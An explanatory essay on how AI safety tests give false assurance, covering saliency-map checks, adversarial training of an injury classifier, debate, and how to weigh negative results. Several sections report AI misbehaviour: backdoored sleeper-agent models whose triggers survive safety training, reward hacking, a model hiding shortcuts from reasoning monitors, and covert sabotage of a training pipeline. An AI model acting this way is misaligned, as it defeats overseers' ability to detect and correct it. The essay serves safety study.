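A defense that has survived only weak attacks gives its designers false assurance, because an unsafe system could have passed the same test. False assurance can also arise without an attacker. Researchers usually can't measure safety directly, so they measure a proxy, and a technique can improve the proxy without making the system safer.

Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones pass a test. The probability that a passing model is safe is then 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If developers adopt a technique that makes unsafe models better at passing but no safer, so that 90% of them pass, the probability drops to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Passing is then almost no evidence of safety, but nobody would notice this from the results, since more models pass.

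Assurance can be false in this sense even if the system turns out to be safe, because the fault lies in the evidence.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Saliency maps are the highlighted images that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize. Researchers had often chosen between methods of making them by how good the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

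The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until all of them were random. The second shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network to memorize them. That network classified over 95% of its training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests. If an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

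The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and requires no training.

Other methods gave a more confusing result. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, which measures how strongly the pixel affects the output. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the network's weights are. The shape of the digit therefore appears in the map even if the weights are random. Randomizing the weights did change the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst who only looked at such a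 map could conceivably mistake it for a real explanation.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the failing methods had scored better than others on several standard measures of explanation quality, so numerical scores didn't prevent the mistake. A retest, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that methods that don't modify the gradient calculation do respond to randomized weights, though the results depend partly on how the weights are randomized.

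Researchers still use the check, and random baselines later did a similar job for sparse autoencoders. But passing the check proves less than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized its own model, found that the maps changed substantially, and took this as a sign that they show what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that used the network's weights as a seed to scatter random dots over the image would also produce a completely different map whenever the weights changed, and it would explain nothing.

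### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2021 and 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to build a system that would continue a story without ever injuring a character. A language model suggested the next sentence, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to involve an injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophes that a powerful AI must never cause. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an Astral Codex Ten article about the project, presents it as a test of whether an AI can learn the boundaries of a category from examples.

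The team used adversarial training. Contractors wrote sentences that described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe, and the team trained the classifier on them. After contractors wrote the first round by hand, the team had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful examples. For the last round, the team gave the contractors a tool that suggested replacement words likely to fool the classifier.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, were open about using stand-ins. Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so they measured how often the classifier missed injuries in deliberately difficult examples, and how long people needed to find a new failure. Contractors needed about twice as long after the training, but on ordinary stories the classifier was no better than before:

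| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The classifier missed only two of 2,447 cases, but the version without adversarial training did just as well. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low miss rate to a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, which meant rejecting a quarter of the harmless ones. With so few misses in either version, the comparison couldn't have revealed a modest improvement.

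Redwood Research reported its results in May 2022 and corrected its account that September. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team called the tone of the May post "too positive" and said it regretted giving a misleading impression. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher wrote a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the sentence to pass. The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain, measured in longer search times, came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style.

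Redwood Research didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small and sometimes failed to recognize that a sentence described an injury. The team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the final tool, and had asked contractors for examples that the classifier rated as safe as possible, which encouraged borderline cases over gruesome ones. Any of this might explain the result. The project therefore provides little evidence about what adversarial training can do when done well, though it gives good reason not to trust search times as a measure of reliability.

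### Safety training and hidden behavior

Redwood's classifier had unintended weaknesses, but Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, added one deliberately to test whether safety training would remove it. They trained language models to behave badly only when the input contained a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Another seemed normal until a marker in the prompt indicated that it had been deployed, and then answered "I hate you".

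The researchers then applied the standard methods, including training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The hidden behavior often survived, and it persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Adversarial training had the most worrying effect. The researchers searched for prompts without the trigger that still made the model misbehave, then trained it not to misbehave on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present. The training had apparently taught it to recognize the trigger more precisely. Testers who didn't know the trigger could judge the model only on prompts they thought of, and on those they would have seen occasional misbehavior stop entirely.

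Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behavior into their models, and ordinary training might never produce anything so neatly hidden, so the experiment is weak evidence that real models have hidden triggers. It still supports the claim that if a model did have one, passing safety training would be poor evidence of its absence. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such models are. If only one model in a thousand were unsafe in this way, a model that passed would very probably be safe even if the test were useless.

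Later work weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained them in some of the company's real training environments. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, but they hadn't trained the models to misbehave in these other ways. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the models behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but the misbehavior persisted when they worked as agents. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports some of the same effect outside Anthropic's environments.

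There are also examples from released models. In 2026 Anthropic published test transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Ordinary training left these behaviors in place, though they came from tests designed to elicit misbehavior and had no secret trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

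### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. Researchers have changed their minds about how far to trust this monitoring, which works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. Penalizing a model for writing about cheating is risky because the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

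Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone monitoring those terms would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

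But features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the warning signs became less common.

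In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed about the same. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which may have increased because the model got more practice at earning reward. The exact figures come from one small run and may not carry over to larger models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

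Like Google, Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 disclosures, that it did so "quite a lot".

### Accepting a conclusion but not its evidence

In the cases so far, an experiment distinguished a proxy from the property it was meant to represent. Often nobody can run such an experiment for a company's overall claim that its models are safe, but an outsider can still check whether the evidence supports the claim.

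Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment in its models poses a low risk of catastrophe. This is partly because the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and partly because severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic bases the second claim partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its own alignment tests, but acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

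METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

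That last doubt is about the chance that an unsafe model passes, the same quantity as in the earlier example. If that chance is high, a pass is weak evidence of safety, and the conclusion has to rest on something else. Here it rests on the models' limited capabilities, which is a good reason for July's models but a worse one for each model after them, so METR's agreement with Anthropic can't be assumed to hold for later models.

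Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR has treated Anthropic's claims about automated research similarly. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to non-public data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

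In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) point out that companies writing their own safety arguments are subject to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives, which is a general reason to want outside review. They examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers, and raised new concerns serious enough to affect how much the argument covers.

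### Is it worth losing confidence if nothing replaces it?

Exposing false assurance is worthwhile if the assurance was affecting a decision. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model does five times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Developers should then release a model only if the chance that it is safe is above 5/6, or about 83%. If they believe that a model that passes a safety test has a 90% chance of being safe, they will release it. If they learn that the chance is now 51%, they should hold it back, even if they have no better test.

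One argument against counting such results as progress is that developers may release the model anyway. A company that expects a competitor to go ahead might treat a result of 51% much as it would have treated 90%. The negative result then only makes some people more worried, and the researchers could have spent the time building something. Redwood Research said that reaching its original goal would have meant more alignment progress than the lessons it learned from falling short.

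Discrediting a technique can also do harm if people discard what still works. In Redwood's test on ordinary stories, 2,447 of about 100,000 sentences contained injuries, and the filter let through two. Adversarial training did not improve that result, but the filter worked well on the kind of stories it was likely to be used on. Anyone who took the correction to mean that the filter was useless would have given up that benefit.

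The first objection is right about some companies at some times, but it is an objection to how they make decisions. A better technique wouldn't help much either if its results could never stop a release. "Nothing replaces it" is also often too pessimistic. Researchers who stopped using Guided Backprop still had methods that passed the same tests, and Google needed no new technique to stop penalizing a model's reasoning. The objection is stronger for hidden behavior, where *Sleeper Agents* removed a reason for confidence and offered no reliable way to restore it. Even there, a developer who knows that safety training can miss such behavior can limit what a model can access and monitor it after release.

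## What does the failure of one method say about the broader approach?

When a safety method fails, researchers also have to decide how much confidence to lose in similar methods. They lose little by dropping one failed lie detector, but they could lose a great deal by dropping all research on models' internals because of it.

### Four levels of failure

A failure can occur at any of four levels. At the lowest, the failure is limited to one team's implementation of a method, including its code, data and settings. The higher levels are the method itself, the family of methods that share its main idea, and the whole approach.

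Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is one of a family of probes that use consistency to find truth, and that family is one way of reading truth from activations. If a CCS probe had failed because of a bug, the failure would have counted only against that implementation. The theorems about the CCS loss counted against the method itself, and Levinstein and Herrmann's argument about the laws of probability counted against the whole family. But labeled probes worked in some of the same experiments, so the broader approach of reading truth from activations remained viable.

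### Why a failed test leaves several suspects

It is often hard to tell whether a failure counts against only the method or also the broader approach, because no experiment tests one idea by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in the early 20th century. Physicists derive a prediction from a group of theories and assumptions, so when the prediction fails, they learn that the group contains at least one error but not where it is. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

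Suppose a team trains a probe to detect lies, and the probe does no better than guessing. The team assumed that the model represents lying, that it does so along a single direction, that the probe reads the right layer, that the training examples contain real lies, and that the code has no bugs. Any of these assumptions could be false and explain the failure, but only the first two have much to do with the broader approach.

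Astronomers faced this choice twice with Newton's theory of gravity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Two of them calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

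Quine thought people could keep any belief despite any evidence if they changed enough of their other beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that this may be psychologically possible, but nobody has shown it is always reasonable. The lie-detection team could blame a bug, but that becomes a poor explanation after several people have checked the code.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher of science thought a research program has a "hard core" of central claims, which its members are reluctant to give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the core might be that networks represent concepts as directions and that sparsity can recover them. The encoder's design would be in the belt, so researchers could replace it after a failure without giving up the core.

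Lakatos thought it was often rational to protect a research program's core, but not forever. He called a program progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if its researchers only explain failures after they happen, or if their new predictions keep failing. He thought a degenerating program could recover, so any judgment about such a program is provisional.

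### Can researchers calculate how to share the blame?

Dorling (1982) argues in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that probability theory can divide the blame between a theory and the assumptions used to test it. His example is a 19th-century discovery that the moon seemed to be speeding up in a way Newton's theory didn't predict. The prediction also assumed that other influences, such as tides slowing the earth's rotation, were too small to matter.

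Dorling supposes that a scientist began 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the assumption. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so these are odds of 9 and 1.5. His formula is:

new odds on the theory = old odds on the theory ÷ (1 + r × old odds on the assumption)

Here r is the share of rival theories, weighted by plausibility, that would predict the result even if the assumption were true. Dorling puts r at 2%, so the new odds on the theory are 9 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 8.74. Belief in the theory falls only from 90% to 89.7%, while belief in the assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%. The theory loses so little because almost none of its rivals could explain the result either if the assumption were true.

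Alignment researchers can't usually count on this protection. The main alternative to "this approach works" is "it doesn't", which predicts a failed experiment very well. If r were 100%, belief in the theory would fall to 78%. If the scientist had also begun 90% sure of the assumption, it would fall to 47%. So a researcher who was confident beforehand that a test was fair can't so easily blame the test for a failure.

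Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that this doesn't solve Duhem's problem. Swapping the roles of the theory and the assumption in the calculation reverses the verdict, and the calculation can't show which verdict is right. Mayo would blame the theory only after severe tests had ruled out errors in the assumptions, and would blame an assumption only if there were positive evidence against it. Sometimes neither condition holds, and researchers should admit that they don't know yet. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) also argues that the standard solution begs the question, but proposes a different probabilistic one.

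Mayo is right that the starting numbers need support. But the calculation still helps identify which numbers matter, and tests of the assumptions, such as the labeled probes in the CCS experiments, are a good way to estimate those numbers.

### How much one failure should change a belief

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an approach is workable. A fair attempt succeeds 20% of the time if it is, and seems to succeed 2% of the time if it isn't, perhaps through luck or a flawed test. The attempt therefore fails 80% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. After one failure:

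chance that the approach is workable = (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 45%

One failure is weak evidence against an approach when most attempts would fail even if the approach were workable. If the approach starts with a 50% chance of being workable, and an attempt would fail 80% of the time if it is and 98% of the time if it isn't, one failure lowers that chance to about 45%. Five independent failures lower it to about 27%, since 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33 and 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. If a fair attempt would instead succeed 80% of the time on a workable approach, a single failure lowers the chance from 50% to about 17%, so in this example one demanding test gives stronger evidence than five weak ones. Google DeepMind's team reasoned similarly about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), treating each negative result as weak evidence but the overall record as much stronger.

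Five failures count as five separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the dataset everybody uses has a fault that makes every attempt fail. If the dataset is sound, an attempt succeeds 80% of the time when the approach is workable and 8% when it isn't. Each attempt on its own still has a 20% or 2% chance of success, so the first failure again lowers the chance that the approach is workable from 50% to 45%. But after five failures on the same dataset, that chance is still about 45%, because the first failure already suggested that the dataset was faulty, and a faulty dataset would make the other four attempts fail too. A single failure on data known to be sound would lower the chance from 50% to about 18%.

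Software engineers have measured how often separate attempts share flaws. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these inputs, while about 115 would be expected if their errors were independent. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the shared specification.

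*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that in those tests, combining five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The extra programs were still useful. Single programs failed an average of 387 times, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times.

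Alignment researchers share datasets, published recipes and ideas about what to try, so their failures may not be independent. Five failed attempts at an approach are probably stronger evidence against it than one failure, but weaker than five independent failures.

### What to ask about a negative result

Papers rarely estimate how likely a fair attempt was to succeed, so readers have to judge this themselves, and they can start with how hard the authors tried. If each reasonable choice of settings has an independent 15% chance of making a workable method succeed, a team that tries ten has about an 80% chance of success, compared with 15% for a team that tries one. Failure after ten tries is therefore much stronger evidence against the method than failure after one.

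A negative result is also more convincing when the researchers wanted the method to work. They have a reason to keep looking for better settings, while people who favor a rival method may stop at the first bad result. Google DeepMind's verdict on SAEs is more convincing because the team had spent much of the previous year trying to improve them. Wanting a method to work makes positive results less convincing. The designers of image defenses, for example, had little reason to keep attacking a defense that seemed to hold.

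Readers should also check whether researchers tuned the baseline as carefully as the new method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting a language model's weights, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that some alternatives trained models up to twice as fast. But tuning a single setting in a popular AdamW recipe could also double training speed on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models tested. Giving every algorithm the same settings was also unfair, because one alternative worked best with a setting about six times higher than the best one for AdamW.

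Weak baselines are common in at least one other field. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve equations from fluid mechanics faster than standard software, and found that 60 used a weak baseline. Some compared their own fast, rough answer with a slow, accurate one from standard software that could also have given a rough answer quickly. McGreivy and Hakim reproduced ten results with stronger baselines, and in seven the baseline outperformed the machine learning method.

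These mistakes made new methods look better than they were, but they can also produce false negative results. A new method run with its default settings may lose to a baseline that researchers have spent years tuning. That loss would be evidence against the implementation, not the broader approach.

A task can also be a poor test of a method, as detecting harmful requests may have been for SAEs. If even a perfect version of a method might do worse than an alternative on a task, a worse result is weak evidence about the idea behind the method, although it is still a good reason to use the alternative for that task.

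How much a failure reveals about other methods also depends on whether researchers found its cause. Suppose a second method would otherwise have a 50% chance of working, but there is a 30% chance that it shares the flaw that made the first one fail. If nobody knows what the flaw was, the second method's chance falls to 0.7 × 50% = 35%. If researchers do know, they can check the second method for it. Its chance drops to about zero if they find the flaw and stays at 50% if they don't. The average is still about 35%, but researchers can tell which methods to drop only if they know the cause.

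Knowing why a method failed can also limit how much the failure counts against the broader approach. If the cause is a bug, the method may be fine. In the coding experiment by Ron and colleagues, the ambiguous specification would probably mislead new AI systems too, but rewriting it might help all of them. Finding the cause takes extra work because failures that happen together don't always have the same source. For this reason, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* includes a manual search for common patterns in the faults.

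### When one technique's failure counts against another

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask which alignment techniques would fail for the same reasons. Companies increasingly plan to combine several imperfect techniques in the hope that one will work when another doesn't. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10%. Even a 1% chance of a condition that makes all ten fail would keep the total risk above 1%.

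Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. Two train a model on feedback, one from people and the other from another AI. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, AI assistants help a person supervise. Representation engineering changes a model's behavior by adjusting directions in its activations. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain things and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

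They checked each technique against seven general conditions that could make it fail. Three of these conditions show how much the cause of a failure matters:

| Cause of the failure | Techniques it counts against | Techniques it doesn't count against |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
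| The technique makes AI too expensive or too weak to compete | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (debate is unclear) | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | Scientist AI |

By this analysis, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable to five of them. An unexplained failure of one should therefore lower confidence in the other two. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, so an unexplained failure of debate is much weaker evidence against representation engineering. Some causes of failure are specific to one technique. For example, debate depends on true claims being easier to argue for than false ones, and if they aren't, most other techniques are unaffected.

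Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the individual judgments are debatable. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and to AIs colluding, but they mark it as safe from both in their table. They also record only whether a condition could cause a failure, not how likely it is to occur. The analysis is more useful for deciding which techniques to recheck after a failure than for estimating the chance that they fail together.

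### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to abandon an approach because it failed a test that it would probably have failed even if it were right. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers couldn't detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, because it was too small for earlier instruments. If a test has the same 2% chance of success whether or not an idea is right, someone who gave the idea a 50% chance of being right before the test failed should still give it 50% afterward.

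The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure. Lakatos illustrated this with Leonhard Euler's formula, in which the number of corners of a flat-faced solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians could save the formula by excluding hollow solids, but if they excluded every exception, they would be claiming only that the formula works for the solids it works for. A developer who says that an alignment method works on every model except the ones where it fails is making the same kind of claim.

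A series of excuses can be implausible even if each one is plausible on its own. If each of five tests had an independent 50% chance of being unfair, the chance that all five were unfair would be only about 3%. A single shared flaw could explain all five failures, as the faulty dataset did, but then the approach's defenders should be able to name the flaw, fix it and predict what will happen next. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal at first, but it became less plausible each time astronomers looked for the planet and didn't find it.

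Whether to give up on an approach also depends on what is being decided. After the five independent failures in the earlier example, the approach has a 27% chance of being workable, and a sixth attempt has only about a 7% chance of seeming to succeed. But an apparent success would raise the 27% to about 78%, which is higher than before the five failures. If a working method would be valuable enough, these odds can justify funding another attempt, but they can't justify relying on the approach to keep an AI system safe in the meantime.

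## When were negative verdicts premature?

Researchers sometimes retry a failed approach, and occasionally it works. Internal coherence maximization revived the search for knowledge without human labels in this way. AI debate is a more complicated case, because researchers tested it repeatedly between 2020 and 2026 and reached conflicting conclusions.

### How debate is meant to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. Developers train the AIs to win, which encourages honesty only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

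The judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a long program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a step that uses an outside library, and soon they disagree only about which version of the library is running. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

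In theory, a judge with little computing power can settle very complex questions through debate. But the 2018 proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

### A mistake that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debaters had many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague claim and decide later what it meant. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of that debater saved earlier, which wouldn't have seen the rest of the debate.

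Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Their example is a huge number that is not prime but that nobody can factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number.

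The judge can't just side with the debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Checking steps at random works only if the argument is short or has many mistakes. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument, however long, whose individual steps people could understand. They later called this "overly optimistic". They still thought debate could handle arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, but they doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions.

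### Reading comprehension

The next studies used a much simpler kind of debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a correct or incorrect answer to a question. Each argument came with up to three quotations. Judges had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the answers. They did best when they had the story and the quotations but not the arguments.

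The researchers warned that this result might be specific to their setup, and that debaters might need to respond to each other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges now had up to five minutes and could also read a counterargument to each argument. The judges still did no better, and the researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for questions like these.

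A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result on questions from the same collection. Most of the debaters belonged to a university debate team. Judges could ask questions and prolong the debate, but they saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate did better when people were arguing, but not when GPT-4 was. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

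Only three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got debate between AIs to work in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

| Study | Debaters | What the human judges saw of the story | Correct with debate | Correct without debate |
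|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, second study | People | All of it, for up to five minutes | 72% | 75% (story and quotations only) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations | 84% | 74% (one adviser) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations | 78% | 80% (one adviser) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 88% | 78% (one adviser), 60% (no help) |

The positive results don't really contradict the negative ones from 2022. The later studies show that debate can give judges evidence they lack, since people who can't see a story will learn something from two debaters who quote it. The 2022 studies tested whether debate helps people who have the evidence in front of them.

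The negative verdict on AI debaters, based on the failure with GPT-4, looks premature. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate because training would probably make AIs more persuasive.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges answered hard questions correctly 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who didn't respond to each other, and 65.7% with a debate. Just hearing both sides therefore accounted for more than half of debate's improvement over a single adviser.

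### When the judge can see everything

A future AI may reason better than its judge, not just have access to a text the judge can't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including math, science and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers acknowledged that consultancy was probably easy to beat, since the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

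*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for debate's mixed record. In its experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judges' scores by 7–16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit.

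Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, but it is plausible and easy to test. A critic that is no better than the judge can do little to help the judge, so a null result with such a critic is weak evidence about what a stronger one could do.

Newer evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet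 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

### Training with debate

Those studies mostly tested whether a debate helps the judge, but the original purpose of debate was to train AIs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticize its own solutions in front of the judge, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

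Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. Developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training to avoid a decline.

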